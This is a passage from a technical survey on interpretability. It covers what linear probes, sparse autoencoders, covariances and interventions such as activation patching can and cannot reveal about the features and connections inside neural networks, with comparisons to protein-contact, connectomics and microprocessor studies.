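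Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that linear probes need many more neurons. On the order of k² log m are sufficient for every input with k active features, and on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. For a million features with 100 active at a time, the formulas give the following values, leaving out constants:

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Formula | Neurons |
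|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a sparse solution | All | k log(m/k) | 920 |
| Linear probes, necessary | All | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 20,000 |
| Linear probes, sufficient | All | k² log m | 138,000 |
| Linear probes, sufficient | Typical | k log m | 1,400 |

The second row is only an illustration, because the proof of the lower bound assumes that few features are active relative to m. With k = 100 and an allowed error of 0.5, the proof would apply only above 20 million features.

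The k² comes from interference. A probe for one feature also picks up every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between the probe and that feature's direction. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two random directions overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and all their overlaps have the same sign, the interference is about 1.6, which is larger than the feature's own signal. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels and about 0.16 remains. Most inputs resemble the random case, but a guarantee for every input also has to cover the case where all the signs match.

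Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that with random directions, no noise and any one set of k active features, (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) neurons keep all the errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the 1,400 neurons in the table become about 15,300. The result assumes random directions. In a trained model, features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions, and then the interference no longer cancels.

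An SAE's encoder is close to a set of linear probes. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinear function barely increases the number of features that probes can read on every input. Average accuracy can improve much more. For example, if one neuron holds two non-negative features with opposite signs, h = z₁ − z₂, the best linear prediction explains only half of each feature's variance, as Shi and colleagues note for two features in one dimension. Estimating z₁ as the positive part of h and z₂ as the positive part of −h is exact unless both features are active, which hardly ever happens if they are rare.

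A language model might also use a better decoder than the SAE does. Vompa points out that transformers can implement iterative decoding in principle, so a model could pack its features too densely for a standard SAE to recover.

In synthetic tests, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that learning the features' directions is harder than reading the features once the directions are known. A sparse search using the true directions recovered the features with an average correlation of at least 0.83 at every size tested, even on unfamiliar combinations. Linear probes fell below 0.1 with 10,000 features. The SAEs failed because many of their learned directions were substantially wrong, and running the same sparse search on those directions didn't help.

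### What the covariance matrix leaves open

When D is unknown, the first question is whether the neurons' covariance matrix determines it. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of h is DDᵀ. Replacing D with DQ, where Q is any rotation, gives

(DQ)(DQ)ᵀ = DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ.

*Blind Source Separation* (2016), a tutorial on separating mixed signals, notes that the covariance matrix determines the mixing matrix only up to such a factor.

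The smallest example of superposition has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron has variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the second has variance 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Their covariance is −0.43 + 0.43 = 0. Two perpendicular features with variance 1.5 each, one per neuron, give the same covariance matrix. Rotating the three features, which are 120 degrees apart, by any angle also leaves the matrix unchanged. So we can't tell from the covariance matrix which directions the features have, or even how many features there are. The inverse of the matrix is also diagonal, so the dependence graph has no edge between the two neurons, even though all three features could be driving the first neuron and two of them could also be driving the second.

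In a larger model, the covariance matrix has too few entries to determine the feature directions. With 768 neurons it contains 295,296 distinct numbers, but specifying 16,000 directions of fixed length takes about 12.3 million. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't help, because it returns only perpendicular directions, and at most as many as there are neurons.

There is an exception when D itself is sparse. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) proves that, under a version of faithfulness, covariances can identify a mixing matrix whose zeros form a suitable pattern. In a neural network, this would require many features to have no effect on particular neurons. Features in superposition are often spread over many neurons, so the exception is unlikely to help much.

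### What individual activations add

Now suppose that only one feature is active on each input, with a value of √3 or −√3. Let the three features at 120 degrees each be active a third of the time, and the two perpendicular features half of the time. Both covariance matrices are still 1.5 times the identity, but a plot of the activations distinguishes the two cases immediately. The three features produce six points, at the corners of a hexagon, while the two features produce four points, at the corners of a square. The average fourth and sixth powers of the activations along a given direction also differ:

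| | Three features at 120° | Two perpendicular features |
|---|---|---|
| Average square, any direction | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average fourth power, towards a point | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Average fourth power, midway between points | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Average sixth power, towards a point | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Average sixth power, midway between points | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The fourth powers rule out two perpendicular features. For the hexagon, they are the same in every direction, so they don't show how it is rotated, but the sixth powers do.

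These higher moments can identify D without sparsity if the features are independent. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite an earlier result that the distribution of h determines all the directions if no feature is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line. The result fails with two Gaussian features, because a rotated pair of them has the same distribution. Wang and Seigal determine when D is identifiable with exactly one Gaussian feature. For 768 neurons and random directions, they prove that it is identifiable with up to 294,528 features. Their algorithm uses second- and fourth-order statistics, and 768 neurons have about 14.6 billion distinct fourth-order ones. The method also assumes independence, which many features in a language model plainly lack.

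Identifiability also does not determine how many samples are needed. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) generalises the three-direction example to any number of equally spaced directions in a plane. With q symmetric features, moments of order below 2q contain no information about the rotation. For ten features, estimating the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with 75% probability takes at least about 60 million samples, even if everything else about the model is known. In the paper's main example, though, almost every feature is non-zero on every sample. In the sparse hexagon, without noise, a few dozen samples would usually show all six points, so using sparsity takes far fewer samples here than using the higher moments.

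### When sparsity makes the features unique

When several features are active at once, uniqueness depends on the spark of D. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) defines the spark as the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, each h has at most one explanation with k active features, because the difference between two such explanations would have at most 2k non-zero entries and D would map it to zero.

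The three directions at 120 degrees add up to zero, so their spark is 3 and the activations determine the feature values uniquely only when one feature is active. With two active features, the values (1, 1, 0) produce the same activations as (0, 0, −1). Forbidding negative values removes that ambiguity, but Shi and colleagues note that all three features active at equal strength still produce the same activations as no active features, so no decoder can distinguish these two inputs.

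Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical. A simpler test uses the coherence, which is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions of length 1. Uniqueness is guaranteed for k active features if the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). But with 4,096 directions and 768 neurons, some pair must overlap by at least about 0.033, so this test can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active features. SAEs of that size often allow 40. Random directions would easily pass the spark test, since any 768 of them are linearly independent. However, a high spark still allows combinations of directions that nearly cancel, and a small reconstruction error can then change which features appear to be active. Restricted isometry rules out these near-cancellations as well.

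The results so far assume that D is known. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem for the case where D must be learned. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of samples exactly, using k active features per sample, they must contain the same directions up to order and scale. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the theorem's set of samples has more than 10¹⁹⁴ members. This many samples are sufficient but not necessary. The number is so large because the samples must cover the possible combinations of features, and real text contains only a tiny fraction of those combinations.

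Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend uniqueness to dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that every combination of K features occurs with varied strengths and that D satisfies a one-sided form of restricted isometry. Any exact alternative with fewer features must then use at least 2K of them on some input. For example, if a dictionary replaced "tree" and "sidewalk" with one feature for the two together, it would need a second feature that subtracts the sidewalk to describe a tree on its own.

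An SAE uses the same kind of information, because it is trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few features. An evaluator who had only the neurons' covariance matrix could not train an SAE, because training requires the individual activation vectors.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the true features?

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features under certain conditions. Each input must have only a few active features, an active feature must be reasonably strong, and the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. The most demanding condition is that when one feature is active, the chance that any particular other feature is also active must be well below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. In the paper's simulations with 256 features, where this limit is 6%, the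 share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

The limit is 0.8% for 16,000 features and 0.1% for a million. Unrelated features can easily stay within it. With 50 of 16,000 features active at a time, the average feature is active on only 0.3% of inputs. But related features can far exceed the limit, since a feature for sport would be active nearly every time a feature for football is.

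Peng and colleagues assume only the much weaker condition that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. They prove that a dictionary too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones. But their theorem assumes that training has already found a nearly optimal dictionary, while Chen and colleagues' theorem is about a specific algorithm. A set of features may therefore be identifiable even when that algorithm fails to find it.

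Tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, have given mixed results:

- Song and colleagues used 8 dimensions and 16 features with 3 active. An SAE that keeps only the k largest activations (TopK) matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.
- Wang and colleagues used 80 dimensions and 100 features with 5 active. A plain TopK SAE reached only 0.48, and a version trained to learn its features in a fixed order reached 0.81.
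- Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

So good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the correct features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. SAEs with a more powerful, step-by-step encoder reconstructed the data better by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

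Interpretable features are not much better as evidence. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 when used to edit the model's behaviour, while the trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

### Agreement between training runs

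Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers often train several SAEs from different random starting points and check whether they learn similar features. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched directions for TopK SAEs on language models. They cite earlier work in which standard SAEs shared as few as 30% of their features.

Even identical directions wouldn't guarantee the same activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. This matters for a dependence graph, which a researcher computes from the activations. They therefore measured both kinds of agreement, using 4,096 features with 40 active, on synthetic data with random directions and on a small language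 model, Pythia-160M:

| SAE | Synthetic, directions | Synthetic, active features | Pythia, directions | Pythia, active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| Also penalising overlap | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| Also using a multi-step encoder | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 38% |

The "directions" columns give the average similarity between matched directions. The "active features" columns give the percentage of features active in either run that are active in both. At 40%, two runs with 40 active features each on an input share about 23 of them.

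The full set of changes made the SAEs almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data, but on Pythia it left them slightly less consistent than the ordinary version. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem, since this version also had the lowest reconstruction error. Another possibility is that the activations are not an exact sparse sum of 4,096 features, in which case there may be no single best answer. The ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues also lost some of their advantage on a real model, Gemma-2 2B. Their most important features agreed better than those of a similar earlier method, but their average agreement was lower.

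Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. PCA directions, which depend only on the covariance matrix, mostly had no matches, and the share that matched never exceeded 15%. This is some of the best evidence that individual activations reveal structure that covariances miss.

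However, two directions counted as a match with a similarity of only 0.7, which allows them to be about 45 degrees apart. As Nelson and colleagues point out, two SAEs that disagree about a mechanism can't both be right. But two that agree may still share a mistake that the training objective rewards.

### What a wrong feature does to a graph

Even a fairly accurate feature can create a false edge. Take the chain A → B → C, in which neighbours correlate at 0.8, and suppose that the SAE learns A and C perfectly but B only approximately. Its version of B correlates with the true one, and the rest of its variation is unrelated to the chain. The partial correlations, with unlimited data, are then:

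| Correlation of learned B with true B | A and B, B and C | A and C (no connection) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Holding the learned B fixed removes only part of the relationship between A and C. The three pairs are indistinguishable at 0.8, so no threshold or sparsity penalty could identify the two real connections.

Other errors hide real relationships. Suppose 2% of tokens are about sport and half of those are about football, and that each feature has a value of 1 when active. An SAE could represent these tokens in several ways, all of which reproduce the neurons' activations exactly:

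| Learned "sport" feature | Direction of learned "football" feature | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on all sports tokens | Football | 0.70 |
| 2 on football, 1 on other sports | Football minus sport | 0.89 |
| 0 on football, 1 on other sports | Football plus sport | −0.01 |

The last row uses one active feature on a football token instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Researchers call this feature absorption. The edge between sport and football almost disappears, and two training runs could both make that mistake. Peng and colleagues rule out the last row by assuming that the narrower feature can be stronger than the general one, which would make the learned "sport" value negative. Even then, the first two rows have the same pattern of active features but different correlations.

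An SAE can also merge several features into one. In an SAE with 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. A much larger SAE had separate features for these. In a graph of the smaller SAE's features, the merged feature could have neighbours from geometry, electronics and cinema, which would create paths between unrelated topics.

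Finally, the activations of a learned feature may not show what its direction does in the model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared SAE features with exact ground truth in a synthetic setting. It found that adding a learned direction to the activations can steer a feature even if that direction is never active for it. Researchers can detect this effect only by intervening, not from the covariance between the learned and true features.

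## Where have hidden networks been recovered from correlations, and where has this failed?

Most of the guarantees above give sufficient conditions, so a method may still work when those conditions aren't met. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing an inferred network with a known one. Correlations have worked best when researchers needed only a ranked list of likely links, without their directions.

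### A deep network that correlations provably recover

In *Provable Bounds for Learning Some Deep Representations* (2013), Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues prove that an algorithm can recover a whole deep network, including its hidden units, from samples of its output. In their network, a small random set of units in the top layer is on. Each unit in the next layer adds up the weights from the active units above it and turns on if the total is positive. This repeats down to the bottom layer, which outputs the totals themselves. Each unit connects to about d random units in the layer below, with random weights, where d is far smaller than the number of units n.

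The algorithm adapts an old rule about neurons, that those that fire together wire together. Two units in the same layer that often turn on together probably have positive connections from the same hidden unit above. Let ρ be the share of hidden units that are on. If all the weights are +1 or −1, the algorithm learns one layer in four steps:

1. Link every pair of units that are on together in at least a share ρ/3 of the samples. Pairs with a shared positive input are on together at least 0.9ρ of the time, and other pairs at most (ρd)² of the time.
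2. Find the hidden units. The units that one hidden unit turns on all have links to each other, so they form a cluster. The algorithm picks a linked pair and collects every unit with links to both. If this group is small enough to come from a single hidden unit, it keeps the members that have links to nearly all the others.
3. Work out which hidden units were on in each sample. A hidden unit was on if enough of its cluster was on.
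4. Find the negative connections by elimination. If a unit is on and only one of its positive inputs is on, no other active hidden unit can have a negative connection to it, because that would have cancelled the positive one.

The inferred values of the hidden units then become the data for the next layer up.

Suppose a layer has 100,000 units, d is 10 and 50 hidden units are on at a time, so ρ is 0.0005. Pairs that share an input are on together in at least 0.045% of samples, and other pairs in at most 0.0025%, so the two kinds can be told apart with enough samples. If d is 100, the upper limit for other pairs rises to 0.25%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

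Even here, pairwise correlations are not enough to recover the whole network. The bottom layer outputs real numbers, and for that layer the algorithm averages the products of three units at a time. When the weights are +1 or −1, the algorithm uses on the order of log n/ρ² samples, where ρ is the value at the top layer. When the weights can take any value between −1 and 1, the bound on the number of samples grows with n³ log n, and the theorem guarantees only a network whose outputs have nearly the same distribution as the original's.

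The assumption of sparse random connections means that two hidden units share few targets, so their clusters barely overlap. Without some structure of this kind, step 2 is a version of an NP-hard problem, and no known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently. The weights' random signs keep the share of active units predictable from one layer to the next. The sparse random top layer ensures that unrelated hidden units rarely turn on together, since their clusters could otherwise merge.

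A trained transformer doesn't fit these assumptions. Related features, such as football and tennis, activate together and probably feed many of the same targets. Most weights are not zero, the residual stream lets connections skip layers, and attention multiplies activations. The theorem also allows fewer connections as the network gets deeper, because d must be below n^(1/(ℓ+1)) for ℓ hidden layers. With 12 hidden layers of 100,000 units, each unit could have only about two connections to the layer below. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not random. They say random connections matter less for learning a single layer, but that their proof for several layers depends on them to limit the correlations within each hidden layer.

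### Protein contacts

One of the best practical successes is in protein biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so positions far apart on the chain can touch. When a mutation changes one of two touching positions, a mutation at the other may compensate. Touching positions therefore tend to vary together across many related proteins. But if position 10 touches position 50, and 50 touches 90, then 10 and 90 can also correlate, just as A and C do in the chain A → B → C.

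Jones and colleagues developed PSICOV, which uses the graphical lasso to separate direct from indirect correlations between positions in a protein. Rawi, Mall and colleagues (2016) describe the method in *COUSCOus*. Each position has 21 variables, one for each amino acid and one for a gap, so a protein with 150 positions has 3,150 variables. The covariance matrix has no inverse, partly because some amino acids never occur at some positions, so PSICOV blends it with a diagonal matrix before running the graphical lasso. It then scores each pair of positions by summing the absolute values of their entries in the precision matrix, and subtracts a correction for positions that score highly with every other position.

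Rawi and colleagues tested PSICOV on 146 proteins with known structures. They also tested their own method, COUSCOus, which differs mainly in how it adjusts the covariance matrix before the graphical lasso. Two positions counted as a contact if they were within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other. For contacts between positions at least 24 apart on the chain, the average shares of correct predictions were:

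| Predictions checked, for a protein of length L | PSICOV | COUSCOus |
|---|---|---|
| Top L/10 | 67% | 74% |
| Top L/5 | 58% | 65% |
| Top L | 30% | 33% |

For a protein with 150 positions, about 17 of PSICOV's top 30 predictions would be correct, which is far better than chance because only about 3% of all pairs are contacts. But accuracy falls quickly further down the list, so PSICOV is far from recovering the full graph. The gap between the two methods on the same data shows that the choice of regularisation matters.

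The graphical lasso suits this problem because it estimates a sparse undirected graph, and contacts are sparse and have no direction. According to *Numerical Encodings of Amino Acids in Multivariate Gaussian Modeling*, the benchmark includes only proteins that function as single chains, because contacts between chains could otherwise be mistaken for contacts within one. It provides between 511 and 74,836 related sequences for each protein.

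However, these sequences are not independent samples, because related proteins inherit much of their sequence from common ancestors. *Inverse Ising inference with correlated samples* explains that shared ancestry produces positive correlations between samples, causing biases that do not average out. PSICOV's variables are also far from Gaussian, since each one is either 0 or 1 in each sequence. The method can tolerate these violations of its assumptions because only the strongest links need to be right.

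Using known protein structures improved predictions further. *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* describes MetaPSICOV, which combines several covariation methods with a neural network trained to predict contacts. About 80% of its top L/5 long-range predictions were correct once a protein had around 300 effective sequences, a count that discounts near-duplicates. A similar approach for language models would need many circuits that researchers already understand.

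### Simulated neural recordings

The Connectomics Challenge asked entrants to infer the connections between simulated neurons from calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active. *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (Sutera, Joly and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning method and tests it on four networks. Each network had 1,000 neurons, about 15,000 directed connections (1.5% of the possible ones) and 179,500 time points per neuron.

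The method first filters the recordings to turn the slow glow into sharp events, and gives less weight to moments when much of the network is active. It then ranks all pairs by partial correlation. The challenge scored entries by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real connection ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Sutera and colleagues also report AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of correct connections at different points down the ranking. The averages over the four networks were:

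| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Partial correlation, unfiltered | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Plain correlation, filtered | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Partial correlation, filtered | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Winning entry | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Partial correlation clearly beat plain correlation on filtered data, but partial correlation without the filters did worse than plain correlation with them. An AUROC of 0.94 overstates how well the method recovers connections, because absent connections outnumber real ones by about 65 to 1. If even a small share of the absent connections rank near the top, they can outnumber the real ones there.

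The challenge was also a weak test of whether a method could recover the direction of links. On one of the four networks, a method that found every link but no directions would have scored 0.995 for AUROC, though only 0.79 for AUPRC. Sutera and colleagues also say that their winning entry, which they tuned over 145 submissions, clearly overfitted the simulator. They expected their simpler version to work equally well on new data.

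Panagopoulos later compared methods on six smaller networks from the challenge, each with 100 neurons. The graphical lasso clearly outperformed the winners' way of computing partial correlations, possibly because its sparsity penalty suited the sparse networks.

These simulations met several conditions for success, since the networks were sparse, the recordings were long and every neuron was visible. Das and Fiete (2020) showed in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that this may not be enough. Even with ample simulated data from every neuron, inference was biased towards false connections between strongly correlated neurons. They attributed the bias to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model used for inference. Inference failed for a similar reason on the detector of French legal text, where linear regression gave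 a false connection at any sample size.

Kodama and Loparo (2025), in *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*, also found it hard to recover direct connections. They simulated 300 neurons, three of which had unusually strong connections to many others, and fitted two models to about 1 million spikes: a regression on past spikes and Neuroformer, a transformer for neural data. The connections inferred by the regression explained only 26% of the variance in the true connection strengths, and those inferred by Neuroformer explained 11%. Agreement rose to 48% for the regression and 54% for Neuroformer when Kodama and Loparo instead compared how much input each pair of neurons shared in the inferred and true networks. The three strongly connected neurons may have made the pattern of shared input easier to recover.

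### Recordings that never include every neuron at once

Real recordings usually miss some neurons, which can act as hidden causes. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, addresses the case where each session misses different ones. The method averages the covariance of each pair over the sessions that include both neurons, and so builds up a covariance matrix for the whole network. If the activity x follows x_(t+1) = Wx_t plus independent input, the connection matrix is

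W = Σ₁ Σ₀⁻¹,

where Σ₀ contains the covariances at the same moment and Σ₁ those between one moment and the next. The time order gives the direction of each connection.

W is identifiable if the sessions record every pair of neurons together at least once and Σ₀ has an inverse. If each session includes each neuron with probability p, then log(N²/δ)/p² sessions are enough to cover all pairs of N neurons with probability 1 − δ. For a probability of 95%, this is about 18 sessions for 12 neurons with p = 2/3, and about 2,100 sessions for 10,000 neurons with p = 0.1. A neuron that no session records would still be a hidden cause, and handling it would require something like the sparse-minus-low-rank method.

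On simulated networks of 12 neurons, the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones. The method failed when Simeon recorded all the neurons but did not stimulate any of them. The error was above 4, compared with 0.54 for chance, because the network's own rhythms did not vary in enough independent ways for the covariance matrix Σ₀ to have a stable inverse. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03. A transformer's residual stream has a similar problem, since exact relations between its parts leave its covariance matrix without an inverse.

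The evidence is still limited. Simeon tested only simulated networks of up to 30 neurons, without negative weights, and did not compare the method with established alternatives. The largest source of error was internally generated input that depended on the network's own state, which violates the assumption of independent input.

### Signal flow and anatomy in a worm

Biologists have mapped the connections between neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, so they can test how well the wiring predicts activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded the responses of the others. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310.

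The responses agreed poorly with the anatomy. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, but many such pairs showed no response. Randi and colleagues also used the wiring diagram to build a simulation that accounted for indirect paths. Its predictions of response size were worse than predicting the average. Fitting the strengths and signs of the known connections to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

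Responses differ from what the anatomy predicts partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a direct connection. In worms with a mutation that disrupts this signalling, responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. Randi and colleagues identified 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. The comparison is also limited because the simulation relied on assumptions about timing and nonlinearity, and the genetic changes needed for the experiment made the worms less active than normal.

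Synapse counts also predicted the correlations in spontaneous activity poorly. The simulation based on the wiring did better, and a model based on the measured responses did best. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* similarly finds that the groups of neurons in the signal atlas differ from those in a model based on wiring, although the two datasets do not cover exactly the same neurons.

If the wiring predicts correlations this poorly, inferring the wiring from correlations is likely to be difficult. A transformer should be easier in one respect, because its weights and architecture specify every path a signal can take. But responses in the worm had often travelled through several neurons, and effects in a transformer often pass through several units too. A strong effect of one unit on another therefore doesn't show that they are directly connected.

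### A microprocessor with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and recorded all 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games. They had no measurement noise and could generate as much data as they wanted.

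Correlations between individual transistors were very weak, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch on together. Pairwise correlations can easily miss connections in digital logic. When a circuit adds two random bits, for example, the last digit of the result is uncorrelated with either bit, like the product of two fair coins in the earlier example.

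Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity within five regions of the chip and applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past values of one signal improve predictions of another. The method correctly found that the registers (small stores of data) affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, and that the decoders, which interpret instructions, affect the status bits. But for one game it found a false connection between two parts of the decoder, and for another it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

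Removing transistors one at a time could also mislead. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, but some transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", when it performed a simple operation that the other games didn't need during start-up.

The study is weaker evidence against sparse recovery than it may seem, because Jonas and Kording did not try to reconstruct the wiring between transistors from their activity. Averaging activity over regions also removed most of the detail that such a method would need, and the games put the chip through a narrow range of states. Their main point was that even unlimited data and a complete wiring diagram, which they had from the start, did not explain how the processor works. Standard analyses of the diagram identified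 groups of similar transistors but not the processor's hierarchy of functions.

Responses to the study focused on this wider point. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) linked it to the methods of large brain-mapping projects and noted that *The Economist* had called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty". In a forum post on *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Subutai welcomed the experiment but thought that its conclusion was obvious and that Jonas and Kording had no good alternative to offer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argued that they did not lack data but did lack a theory of which structures perform which computations.

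*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes judging an explanation by whether it is faithful to the computation and much shorter than a full simulation of it. A perfectly recovered graph of a language model could fail this standard if it had millions of edges. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) supports testing methods on fully known systems, as interpretability researchers now do with transformers whose circuits they already know.

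## What do interventions and known weights add?

Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to measure which neurons respond when others fire. A researcher with full access to a language model can set any activation, rerun the model on the same text, record everything that changes, and read the weights directly. This access settles many of the questions that covariances leave open, although interventions can also mislead.

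### Activation patching and its approximations

The standard intervention is activation patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the example of a model that should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The method takes three runs:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt. Record the activations and a score, such as the probability of "are" minus that of "is".
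2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and record the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run.

The change in the score measures how much that activation matters for the task. To test a single connection from unit u to unit v, the researcher replaces u's output only in the sum that forms v's input. If the units are heads and MLP layers, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and testing each one requires a separate run.

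Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once. Let z_u and z′_u be the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let the loss L be the negative of the score. The estimated change in L from corrupting the connection is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

where ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. EAP therefore assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the corrupted value. One backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of connections.

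Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that edge attribution patching (EAP) recovered known circuits better overall than a much slower search based on real patching. But its scores for individual edges were inaccurate. In a small model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects.

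EAP also fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss is max(0, 1 − z), and corrupting the prompt lowers z from 2 to 0. The loss rises from 0 to 1, but its gradient at z = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)),

where s and s′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and k runs from 1 to m. With m = 5, and if z changes in step with the embeddings, the gradient is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three. The score is −2 × −0.4 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

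Hanna and colleagues compared the methods by faithfulness, roughly the share of the model's performance that remains when they corrupt every connection outside the circuit. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG generally matched or beat EAP. But on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, both levelled off at about 0.6, while real patching quickly passed 0.8. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a method to assign the scores, and the method outperformed every baseline tested on a circuit-finding benchmark.

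### Ambiguities that an intervention settles

Suppose two units, A and B, have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A may feed B with a weight of 0.5, or an unmeasured cause may feed both. Raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5 in the first case and has no effect on B in the second, because setting A by hand disconnects it from its causes.

Interventions also separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the chain A → B → C, raising A by 1 raises C by 0.64. If the researcher raises A while holding B at its original value, C doesn't change, so A has no direct connection to C.

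When A and B are independent with mean zero, the product Y = AB is uncorrelated with both of them. Intervening on A can still show the connection. On a prompt where B is 2, changing A from −1 to 1 moves Y from −2 to 2. On a prompt where B is −2, the same change moves Y from 2 to −2, so the average effect over many prompts would also be zero. A researcher therefore has to look at the size of the effect on each prompt before averaging.

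An intervention would also show that the inferred connection to the detector of French legal text is false, because setting the feature for "French, legal or both" by hand doesn't change the detector's output.

### How many interventions identify a causal graph?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, 2012) worked out how many experiments a researcher needs without prior knowledge of the graph. In each experiment, the researcher randomises a chosen set of variables and observes how all the variables depend on one another. The experiments are sufficient if, for every pair of variables, one experiment randomises exactly one of the two and another randomises neither.

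A researcher can cover all the pairs in few experiments by numbering the units in binary and, in the k-th experiment, randomising every unit whose k-th digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the two units. A final experiment with no randomisation completes the second test for every pair. For 16,000 units this takes 15 experiments, compared with 15,999 when randomising one unit at a time. In general, about log₂N + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and in the worst case that many are needed. Each experiment still needs enough samples to test for independence.

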